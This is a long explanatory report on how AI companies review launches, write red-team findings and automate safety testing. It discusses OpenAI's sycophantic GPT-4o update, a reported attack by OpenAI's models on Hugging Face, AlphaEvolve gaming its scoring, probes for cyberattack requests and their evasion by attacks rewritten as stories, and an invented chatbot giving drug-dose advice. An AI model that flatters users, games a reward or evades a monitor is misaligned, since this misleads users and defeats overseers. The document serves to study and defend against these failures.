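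The drawback is that problems the law doesn't cover get dropped. One interviewee whose team had moved to compliance said that it was now doing right by the company, "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". Legal and policy staff also often decide which products count as high-risk and so get the most thorough reviews, which means a lawful but harmful product may never reach a reviewer.

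Caution about legal exposure can cause harm. Ahlawat and colleagues mention decisions to block or change a model's output whenever certain identity terms appear. This lowers the company's risk of producing something offensive, but it also leaves people who use those terms about themselves out of the product.

Compliance can also become a formality. Ahlawat and colleagues draw on Waldman's work on privacy law, where vague rules let companies' own lawyers and consultants define what compliance means. Regulators and courts then come to accept having a procedure as evidence of compliance. A release review that exists mainly to satisfy a regulator can therefore succeed without changing a product.

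Companies can limit the damage by rating severity by harm and noting any legal duty separately. A serious but lawful harm can then still be rated "high" and block a launch. Lawyers won't press for a fix, but someone senior will have to sign for the risk.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of a warning that arrived in time but was overruled. The sycophancy began in training. OpenAI explains that it trains a model by rating its answers to prompts with several *reward signals* and adjusting it to produce more of the answers that rate highly. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

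Before launch, OpenAI tested the new version with *offline evaluations*, which are fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on the evaluations that tested behaviour. In an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it.

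The A/B test was probably a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to please users would do well on that test. OpenAI has since conceded that the test lacked the right signals.

The remaining evidence came from expert testers. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's behaviour rules well and spent a lot of time talking to each new model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers didn't explicitly flag it. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

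OpenAI went with the positive signals from users. The company used "we" throughout its account, so outsiders can't tell who made the decision or whether the testers had any way to object.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. A tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to delay an update that users like, and experienced testers may well be uneasy about many models that turn out fine. OpenAI hasn't published how often that happens. The weakness was in the process. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone had agreed beforehand how much an expert's unease should count against good scores, so the company had to decide with a finished update waiting, and it went with the scores.

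The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A delay of a few days before launch would have been minor by comparison.

OpenAI afterwards adopted a rule that a tester's judgement can be enough to block a launch over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. The rule also requires explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and might let volunteers try some versions early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, but it concluded that no launch is small.

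The new rule leaves open how strong a tester's impression has to be, and who judges that. The shop's severity table has the same gap, since its four levels cover only failures that someone can already describe. A fifth level, "unrated", would cover cases where an experienced tester thinks something is wrong but can't say what. That rating would delay the launch for a fixed time, perhaps three working days, while the testers tried to turn the impression into a test. For GPT-4o, that might have meant a few dozen conversations in which a user describes a terrible plan and asks for an opinion. If the tests found nothing, the launch would go ahead at the end of the three days.

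### Who can stop a release in 2026

OpenAI's rules have become stricter since then, mainly because its models have become more dangerous. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, applies a severity level the company had defined in advance. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that its Astra model met this definition, so the model needed stronger safeguards. The level rates what a model can do rather than faults in a product, but like the shop's table, it sets the consequence before the result is known.

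OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists the stages as research, internal use by employees, and public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions must go to these bodies.

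The process can stop a release. OpenAI says it pauses training or holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. But this is the company's own account, and it doesn't include whether anyone wanted to launch the model and was overruled. If everyone agreed to the delay, it was a much easier test of the rule than a delay the product side opposed would have been.

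OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training with reward signals). Ideally, these documents would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the framework. If it works, reviewers would see problems while the model is still in training, when the company can do more to fix them than add a filter.

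A company can change its safety rules while a model is under review. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical level. The breach was an attack by OpenAI's own models on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was adding protection, including monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power, but a company could just as easily loosen a rule when a valuable model is about to break it. Teams should therefore agree on which version of the rules applies to a launch, and relaxing those rules after seeing the results should require the same approval as accepting the risk.

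### Whether blocking powers make teams hide their work

Giving safety staff the power to refuse a launch could backfire. A product team that expects a refusal has a reason to keep its launch date quiet, or to consult the safety team so late that stopping the launch would seem absurd. The safety team would then know less about upcoming launches, despite its new formal power.

Ahlawat and colleagues heard about secret launch dates and unilateral decisions, which offer some support for this worry. But they link the secrecy to pressure to release new technology quickly, and the lack of consultation to disorganisation or resentment of outside advice. Product teams evidently avoid even safety staff who can't block them, so removing the power to block wouldn't solve the problem.

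The product manager in Smith and colleagues' study objected more narrowly, and more convincingly, to refusals that leave a team stuck.

A common argument for compulsory review is that it makes teams plan ahead. An interviewee at a company with such a review told Ahlawat and colleagues that it had become "just another thing" teams go through before release, alongside the privacy, accessibility and security reviews. Because product teams knew the review was coming, they had to think about possible harms in advance.

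That evidence is also thin, because it comes from someone who worked on AI ethics and had reason to think well of the review. Ahlawat and colleagues didn't ask the product teams whether they had started earlier. Another interviewee said that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, though the two accounts may describe different companies.

A company could settle the question for itself from records it probably already has. It would compare how many weeks ahead of launch product teams first contacted the safety team, before and after the review became compulsory, and count the launches that bypassed the review. Introducing the review one division at a time would make the comparison much more convincing.

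Without such figures, a compulsory review still looks better than an optional one. Teams can easily skip an optional review, but they would struggle to hide a whole launch from a check done alongside the security review. They can still show the reviewers flattering results, so the safety team should choose the tests and run them on the version that users will get. It should also keep the list of failures that can block a launch short, because product teams have less reason to stay away if most visits end in advice and a date.

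## Writing findings and guidelines that a product team can act on

A product manager who has three working days to decide on a finding needs a report with enough information to make the decision. If she has to ask which version the testers used or what they counted as a failure, she will spend most of that time on correspondence. The testers can write these details down in minutes during the week of the test, but a month later someone has to reconstruct them.

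### A vague finding and a usable one

The following example is invented, including every number in it. A health insurer has a chat assistant that answers members' questions about claims and coverage, and the insurer has instructed it not to give medical advice. A red team discovers that in long conversations it sometimes tells members how much of a drug to take. A tester in a hurry might report it like this:

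> The assistant can be manipulated into giving unsafe medical advice. Severity: high. Recommend strengthening guardrails.

The product manager can't do much with that, even if it is all true. She may take "manipulated" to mean that only a determined attacker would see the problem, when the testers had posed as ordinary members and asked ordinary follow-up questions. The usable version has seven parts.

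| Part | Usable version | What the change gains |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | After about 20 turns (a turn is one message and its reply), the assistant told a member with kidney disease that she could double her evening dose of ibuprofen. Full conversation attached. | Nobody has to guess what "unsafe medical advice" means |
| How to reproduce it | Version 3.2, default settings. Ask about coverage for a painkiller for 18 to 20 turns, then ask what to do if the pain continues. In 20 other conversations that opened with the pain question, the assistant always refused. | An engineer can see the failure the same morning, and knows that short tests will miss it |
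| How often | 14 of 50 test conversations (28%, 95% interval about 17 to 42%). Testers steered all 50 towards doses. | The team knows it isn't a one-off, and how rough the rate is |
| Who is harmed, and how badly | Members on regular medication, above all those with kidney disease or on blood thinners. A wrong dose could put someone in hospital. About 1,800 of 90,000 conversations a month pass 20 turns. | The product manager can check the severity rating instead of taking it on trust |
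| Responsible component | Suspected: the software that shortens old messages from about turn 18, which may drop the rule against medical advice. Not confirmed, because the testers can't see its logs. | The finding goes to the right engineer, with a first thing to check |
| Possible mitigations and costs | (a) Repeat the rule with every message: half a day. (b) Block replies that name a dose: two weeks, and it will block some answers about how many tablets a plan covers. (c) Restart the conversation after 15 turns: one day, and it will annoy members with complicated claims. | The team can choose, and can start with the cheap option today |
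| Test that counts as fixed | No dose advice in 150 conversations under the same conditions, and correct answers to 50 ordinary questions about drug coverage. | Both sides know when the work is finished, and a fix that ruins the product doesn't pass |

People misread the frequency most easily. The 95% interval is the range of true failure rates reasonably consistent with 14 failures in 50 tries, and here it is wide. The engineers could change nothing, run another 50 conversations and get 10 failures by chance, so a fall from 28% to 20% would not show progress. The pass mark requires 150 conversations because a system with a true failure rate of about 6% could still get through 50 without a failure.

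The 28% applies only to long conversations that turn to the dose of something the member takes, so it isn't the share of all members the assistant misadvises. If one in ten of the 1,800 long conversations a month turns to dose, that makes 180, and at the tested rate about 50 of them would end in dose advice. One in ten is a guess, and the testers probably pushed harder than most members would, so 50 may be much too high. But the product manager can check the guess against her own logs, which she couldn't do if she were given only the word "high".

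Being able to reproduce a failure matters most to the engineer. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 18 people who build software on models that someone else trained, and surveyed 86 more. These developers found it hard to update their systems partly because they had difficulty reproducing safety problems. Failures are harder to reproduce in AI products than in ordinary software because the same message can produce a different reply each time. An engineer who tries the insurer's conversation once and gets a refusal may close the ticket, so the report should say how many tries to expect. At a 28% failure rate, ten attempts will produce at least one failure about 96% of the time.

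The component entry separates what the testers saw from what they suspect. Testers often can't see inside the product, so a wrong guess stated as fact can send an engineer looking in the wrong place for a week. It's better to write "suspected" and name someone who could confirm it.

Listing several mitigations, with rough estimates of the time each would take, leaves the choice with the product team and helps avoid the disputes over ownership that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about. The safety team will get some of the estimates wrong, but an engineer who corrects "two weeks" to "three days" has at least started planning the fix.

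All of this takes perhaps half a day per finding, so a red team with 300 successful attacks can't do it for each one and should first group them by suspected cause. If 40 come from the same shortened history, they make one finding with 40 conversations attached, and the product manager has one decision to make.

### Why the test conditions must travel with the number

The insurer's 28% depends on what the testers had been told to do. To measure how much such instructions matter, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. They found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Their length ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some never defined harm, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Testers had anywhere from thirty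 minutes to two weeks.

Then they ran a simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. A single attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models that anyone can download. Another model judged whether each attack had worked. Discarding faulty responses left 20,812 results.

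| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| A definition of the harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail in naming the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. On one well-guarded model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm" and 5.3% when they named the manufacture of a particular poison, presumably because the explicit request triggered a refusal. Changing the kind of harm in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack.

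The evidence is stronger for level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues varied experimentally, than for worked examples or definitions. The five source texts already differed in whether they had those features, so any other difference between the texts could explain the gaps in those rows. The attackers were also all models, and human testers might respond less to the wording, or differently.

Fourteen conversations in which the insurer's assistant recommends a dose prove that it can happen, whatever the testers were told, and an engineer can start work from one of them. For a single finding, then, the paper goes a little far in calling a success rate reported without the testers' instructions "uninterpretable". The instructions become essential when someone compares two rates. Suppose the first testers had worked examples of how to steer a chat towards doses, and a new contractor later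 repeats the test from a brief without any. In the simulations, success rates were about a third lower without examples. A drop of that size would turn 28% into about 19% with no change to the assistant, and the company might well mistake it for an improvement.

So a finding should include the testers' instructions word for word, the product version and settings, who or what attacked it, how many tries and how much time they had, and who judged the replies and by what rule. For the insurer, the rule might be that a reply fails if it names an amount or frequency for a specific drug, with a pharmacist deciding doubtful cases. If the instructions are too dangerous to circulate, for example because they contain working attacks, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along the 13 dimensions instead.

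### What teams do with a guidebook

Unlike a finding, a guideline doesn't come with an example of a failed conversation, and product teams use it quite differently. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 practitioners from 23 product teams at 14 organisations about the People + AI Guidebook, Google's public collection of advice, examples and workshop material for designing AI products. The interviewers expected to hear how people had used it to design features, and they did, but they also heard a great deal about persuading and teaching colleagues.

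One designer had given a talk based on the guidebook to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few people had built internal courses around its chapters. Eleven of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, using the guidebook as a benchmark. Teams also adopted its vocabulary, which helped because colleagues had been using the same word for different things. The guidebook also gave weight to recommendations that might otherwise have sounded like personal taste. A product manager said the stronger pitch was "we should do this, because it's tied to this guideline or principle".

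The guidebook helped much less with deciding what to build. A search team had asked its data scientists to predict when all the results would finish loading, and only later learned that users cared about the first three. Advice on explaining or correcting the prediction could not have fixed that feature. People also wanted examples from their own field. Someone working on medical imaging needed imaging examples, because general medical ones weren't close enough. In a voice product the best practice may be to repeat back what the user said, while a chat product should offer several options.

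They also couldn't tell whether following the advice had worked. One researcher wanted to know what other teams treated as "good enough" for launch. When another proposed adding explanations to a product, her team's only objection was "what priority is this?" Her design team responded by mocking up a few versions and testing them with users, in effect producing a finding to support a guideline.

The interviewees were a favourable sample because the researchers recruited people who already used the guidebook. Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google, as did all five authors at the time of the study. The interviewees' complaints are more convincing than their praise, because they liked the guidebook enough to keep using it. None of them was an engineer.

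The developers studied by Gao and colleagues worked more closely with the code, and many had no usable guidance. In the survey, 79% agreed that interpreting safety policy was a challenge. One interviewee cited a rule against using any "untrusted third-party library", meaning code written by outsiders. Nobody had defined "untrusted", so the developers sometimes had to decide for themselves. As a result, practices varied. One developer's company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team elsewhere had a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with a shortage of staff as the most serious challenge, at 4.26 out of 5.

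Gao and colleagues also sorted 874 incidents from a public database of AI failures. About 31% involved people using a system irresponsibly, using it for something it wasn't meant for, or trusting it too much. Insurance members asking a claims assistant about doses would belong in that group. The surveyed developers rated this the least important of eight concerns, but still gave it 4.21 out of 5 for importance. A guideline could usefully describe how people use products for things they weren't designed to do. It is unknown whether better guidelines would have prevented any of the incidents, because the database doesn't record what guidance the developers had.

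### Whether reading a code changes decisions

The most direct test of whether written principles change decisions is an experiment that predates products like ChatGPT. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company, then gave them 11 short dilemmas, such as whether to build software that behaves differently when a regulator is testing it. About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

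The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at it didn't change the result.

A null result from groups this small can't rule out a moderate effect. In the dilemma about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code and 59% of the others chose the same option, a gap that can easily arise by chance with about 50 people in each group. The comparison group had also been primed to think about ethics, so the experiment tested only whether a specific code, read once, adds anything to a general reminder when people answer a questionnaire. The result does suggest that emailing engineers a set of principles is unlikely to do much.

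Nineteen students in the experiment mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. None of the 19 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing about the scandal may not have caused the difference. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their own decisions resemble well-known cases. A safety team can do that with little effort by putting a real incident beside each rule.

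Later surveys haven't overturned the discouraging result, though they rely on self-reports. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people with AI development roles in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Familiarity with ethics principles varied more among people with the same role than between roles, so a company can't assume that all its product managers know the principles because one does. Researchers in the survey said they lacked precise guidance for writing ethics statements. Nobody checked the survey answers against products.

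The insurer's rule "do not give medical advice" leaves people to decide for themselves what counts as advice, such as whether the assistant may quote the maximum dose from the leaflet in the box. Many internal guidelines in Yildirim and colleagues' study paired a good example with a bad one, and one design lead drew four versions of the same feature, from worst to best. The insurer could do this with replies, listing "Your plan covers 60 tablets a month" as acceptable and "you could take two more tonight" as unacceptable. Someone with authority has to decide whether quoting the leaflet is allowed. An engineer can test whether the assistant breaks the guideline once it includes that decision, a few dozen test conversations and the name of the person who settles new doubtful cases.

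### When a checklist helps

Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, but they didn't test one. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, had already studied what would make such a checklist work. They designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, in 14 interviews and then two rounds of workshops.

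Participants liked the idea of a checklist mainly because it would make the work official. Fairness problems came up when somebody happened to notice one, and that person then had to be what one participant called "this annoying squeaky wheel". A line on a required form lets a junior designer raise a fairness problem without seeming to block the launch. Another participant said that overloaded teams first drop work that isn't part of an official process.

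They wanted the items to come up when the team was stopping anyway. Aviation and surgery, the two fields borrowed for comparison here, have a long history of checklists designed without regard for this. Surgeons at first refused to use theirs. In aviation, manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures, and pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks. Pilots sometimes missed critical actions as a result, and a series of crashes in the 1980s led to a research programme on how crews used the lists.

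Participants worried most about box-ticking. Most existing AI ethics checklists asked yes-or-no questions, which make a hard judgement look like a formality. Numerical targets worried people too, and one participant said that a required number of things becomes "easy to game". Madaio and colleagues therefore left thresholds out and used verbs such as "scrutinize", so that teams would have to talk. They recorded what practitioners expected of a checklist but didn't measure whether products became fairer.

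The final list was also long, with many items across six stages from first idea to later updates. For a second study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt the checklist to their own work, which three of them had already done on the job. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power through a system, but predicted that the team would reply: "What's something actionable?" Adapting the list took work, because someone had to turn each item into tasks and decide what the team must do now and what could wait. Participants mostly expected the product manager to do this, but they were unsure who would decide whether an item was complete. One benefit was that teams that argued over the items at a kickoff meeting could refer back to that conversation months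 later.

A short checklist works best for steps that people know how to do but tend to forget under pressure. "Run the long-conversation test on the version that members will get" is a good item for the insurer, because the step is clear and a colleague can see whether anyone did it. "Have you considered medical misuse?" is a bad item, because a person who wants to launch can simply answer "yes" and nobody can check the answer. The insurer could instead ask that person to attach the three worst replies from long conversations about medicines and name the pharmacist who read them.

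The pass mark in the insurer's finding is harder to game because the safety team runs those 150 conversations. Teams could more easily game a threshold they report on themselves, so open questions about who might be harmed are better discussed in a meeting, with a few lines written afterwards on what the team decided to change.

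## Delivering findings early and in the team's own tools

Suppose that in March an engineer at the health insurer rewrites the software that shortens old messages. In June she gets an excellent report showing that long conversations can end in dose advice. By then she is working on appointment booking, so she has to put that aside, reopen the code and remember why she started shortening messages at turn 18. A colleague has since built a search feature on the shortened messages, so a change that would have taken an hour in March now means retesting two features. If the launch is a week away, she will probably add a filter and leave the design alone.

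The same report would have been much easier to act on if it had arrived on the day of the rewrite, when she had the code open and nothing else depended on it. Better writing can't make up for the delay. Software companies have some figures on how much timing matters, because they have been sending their engineers automatic fault reports for about twenty years.

### One analysis, two ways of delivering it

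The clearest comparison comes from ordinary software, where *static analysis* tools look for faults in a program's code without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of delivering the results of one such tool, Infer, which finds faults including some that can crash a phone app.

At first Infer ran once a night on all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, but developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues.

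The team then moved Infer into code review, where a colleague reads a change before it joins the main code. Whenever a developer submitted a change, Infer analysed it and posted its results as comments in the review tool. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

Facebook's developers attributed the difference to relevance and the effort of switching between tasks. Someone who opens the review tool to discuss her change is already thinking about that code. A comment there also reaches the person who just made the change, while an item on a nightly list may concern code written by someone who has left the company. The Infer team aimed to post comments within 15 to 20 minutes, because after an hour the discussion might be over. By default, Infer reported only faults the change had introduced, so developers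 didn't have to deal with their predecessors' mistakes.

The team compared one period with the next and did not assign developers or faults to the two methods at random. A jump from almost nothing to 70% is too large to be chance, but the comparison can't show how much of it came from timing alone, because other things changed too. The nightly list included old faults already in the app, while the comments concerned new ones. The comments went to the author of the change, and a human reviewer could also see them. The figure for the list rests on only 20 to 30 issues, and the people reporting it worked on the tool. The fix rate also varies with the type of fault. Developers fixed about half of the reports from a later analysis of errors that occur when parts of a program run at the same time.

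Lists of findings do work for people whose job is to go through them. Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, posts its most reliable results on the developer's change. It sends less certain ones to an on-call security engineer and lists the rest for security engineers who review whole projects. Only about a third of its fault categories were reliable enough to check on each change. Even so, over six months Facebook stopped 211 severe faults during code review and found 122 in the main code.

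### Why code review was not enough at Google

Google also put automatic comments into code review, and its first attempt failed. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three unsuccessful attempts to get engineers to use the tool FindBugs. The first, in 2006, was a dashboard that few engineers visited. Staff then began filing bug reports by hand, and during a "Fixit" week in May 2009 hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the tool's warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. They may have been right to leave many of the others, since *The Google FindBugs fixit* (Ayewah and Pugh, 2010) found that few of the issues seemed to be causing serious problems in production.

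The third effort posted FindBugs warnings as code-review comments, much as Facebook later did. Google dropped this effort in 2011 when it replaced its review tool. False alarms had made engineers distrust the warnings, and colleagues on the same project saw different warnings because each had personal settings.

Google's next system, Tricorder, had a stricter rule. Sadowski and colleagues count a report as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the report is correct. A check can appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its reports are effective false positives. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and the Tricorder team switches off a check that gets too many "Not useful" clicks until its author improves it. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about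 250 times. About once a week, someone complained that one particular check was wrong. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped once the team reworded its message.

Developers at Google also told the company that they considered 74% of the issues flagged while they were building their code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the main codebase. Timing explains only part of this gap, because testing and review have usually removed the serious faults by the time code has been in use for a while. The same effect probably applied to Facebook's nightly list.

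### Running safety tests on every change

A company can run safety tests automatically whenever someone changes an AI product by installing a new model version, editing the system prompt, or altering the filters and other software around the model. It can post the results where engineers already look for their other test results.

The insurer could start with the failure it knows about. The testers turn their long conversations about painkillers into a script, and a second model judges whether any reply recommends a dose. When an engineer edits the prompt or the message-shortening software, the test system runs the script on the old and new versions. It then posts the difference beside her change, with the worst conversation attached. Long conversations take time and money to run, so the insurer might divide the tests up like this:

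| When | What runs | Who sees the result first |
|---|---|---|
| On each change, within about 15 minutes | 50 conversations based on known failures, including some long ones | The engineer who made the change and her reviewer |
| Every night | Several hundred long conversations | The safety team, which confirms failures before passing them on |
| On each new model version | All the product's tests, plus open-ended attacks by the red team | The safety team and the person responsible for responding |

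The same version of an AI system can pass a test and fail it an hour later, a problem Infer mostly avoided. Suppose the assistant gives some kind of medical advice in 2% of test conversations, and the testing system runs 50 conversations for each change. If a single failure raises an alarm, about 64% of harmless changes will set it off. If an alarm takes four failures, only about 2% of harmless changes will, but a change that raises the true rate to 10% will go undetected about a quarter of the time. The larger nightly run should catch most of those. A single reply that could put someone in hospital still deserves attention, and it can go to the safety team first, as Zoncolan's less certain results go to the engineer on call.

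A test shouldn't block changes until the product can pass it, or failures that engineers didn't cause will hold them up. To avoid this, Google's compiler teams fixed every existing instance of a fault before they made the check for it compulsory. They sent the proposed fixes to the teams that owned the code. Of the developers surveyed about these fixes, 57% were happy to have received one and 2% responded negatively. A safety team could similarly send a tested system prompt change with its first failing result.

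### Safety measures in A/B tests and shared services

Some faults appear only when real users try a product, so safety metrics also belong in A/B tests. In Ahlawat and colleagues' study, the ethics teams that built fairness or toxicity metrics into A/B testing platforms usually tried a metric on one product first, then packaged it for everyone to use. A global company may have hundreds of user groups to compare, too many for anyone to check before each decision. One team considered summarising the results by how much they varied between groups and which groups were outliers.

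Other teams ran measurement as a central service, or offered classifiers and blocklists for harmful content that any product could use. A shared classifier saves each product team from building its own, and all of them benefit when the safety team improves it, but they also all miss the harmful content that it fails to detect.

The interviewee whose team had put a fairness metric into its company's A/B platform warned that this didn't make people act on it. Facebook's code-review comments probably did better partly because code review already requires a response. At Google, reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including the automatic ones, even though management doesn't usually order engineers to use static analysis. There may be nobody waiting for a response to a fairness score. Fairness problems are also harder to fix, since closing a gap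 between groups of users may require new data or reduce revenue, while a developer can often repair a crash in minutes. The thresholds and named owners that the teams agree on before testing should therefore also cover safety metrics in A/B tests.

### Rebuilding a research method for Gemini

Shared tools often start as research, but Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that much of the academic work on fairness, toxicity and explainability doesn't fit real products. Many fairness methods, for example, assume that a company knows its users' demographics. Teams without this information used language, region or zip code as a rough substitute.

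Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe in detail what it took to adapt one safety method. They wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. A second language model can read every request, but this could double the computation if the second model is about as capable as the first. A *probe* adds very little computation because it uses numbers the model already computes as it reads. These numbers, called activations, form a long list for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise these requests from the activations.

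The simplest research version, a linear probe, scores each token and averages the scores. This works fairly well on short requests. But Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can put a short harmful request before or after a huge amount of harmless code. The harmful tokens then barely change the average, so the probe misses the attack. An attention probe, which instead learns how much weight to give each token, had nearly the same problem.

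Training the attention probe on long inputs solved the problem, but the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The engineers had to keep moving data in and out, which made training cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues therefore changed how the probe combines its scores. The design they selected computes a weighted average for each group of ten tokens and uses the highest one. A harmful passage then stands out however much text surrounds it, and the probe can learn this from short inputs alone.

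Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on very long inputs, because the probe has many more chances to raise one. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
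| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with training on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20-part version | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Because most of the product's users are harmless, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack when they set the probe's threshold. They then had the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

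Google has since used this work in probes for public versions of Gemini. The percentages above come from test sets. The redesign solved the problem of length, but the method still has a serious weakness against attackers who adapt. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them, and Flash missed 21%.

### How automatic delivery goes wrong

False alarms become a bigger problem as a tool reaches more people. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks. The probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in 80 would be real. Passing uncertain cases to a slower, more accurate check makes such a system usable.

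If nobody filters the alerts, people stop reading them. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Fix Patterns for FindBugs Violations*, warn that developers who get too many false alarms become used to the reports and overlook severe faults. The idea of *alert fatigue* also comes from software, but AI teams have at least as much reason to worry about it, because random variation sets off additional alarms. A safety team can follow Google's example by counting the alerts that lead to no action and withdrawing the noisiest tests until it has improved them. Before withdrawing a test, the team should read the ignored alerts, because an engineer may have ignored a correct warning to avoid delaying her launch, and switching off the test would then hide a real problem.

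Teams can also tune a product to the test without making it safer. If the insurer's engineers see the same 50 test conversations after every change, they can keep editing the prompt until all 50 pass. Each edit looks like progress, so they can do this without meaning to cheat. The resulting assistant may refuse to discuss ibuprofen but still recommend doses of naproxen.

Kramár and colleagues saw this happen quickly when they used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. Some of the apparent improvement was luck in the scoring, and the gains were smaller on new test data. In a separate task, AlphaEvolve wrote attacks to get past a model's defences. Some were so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing reply as a success. The researchers changed the rule, and they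 recommend also tracking measures that the system isn't trying to improve. The insurer could similarly keep some conversations hidden from the engineers and replace them regularly.

Automatic tests miss some problems because nobody has thought of a test for them, or because the tests leave out the conditions that cause them. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and it later found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Even a good test could therefore have underestimated the problem if it was run without that memory.

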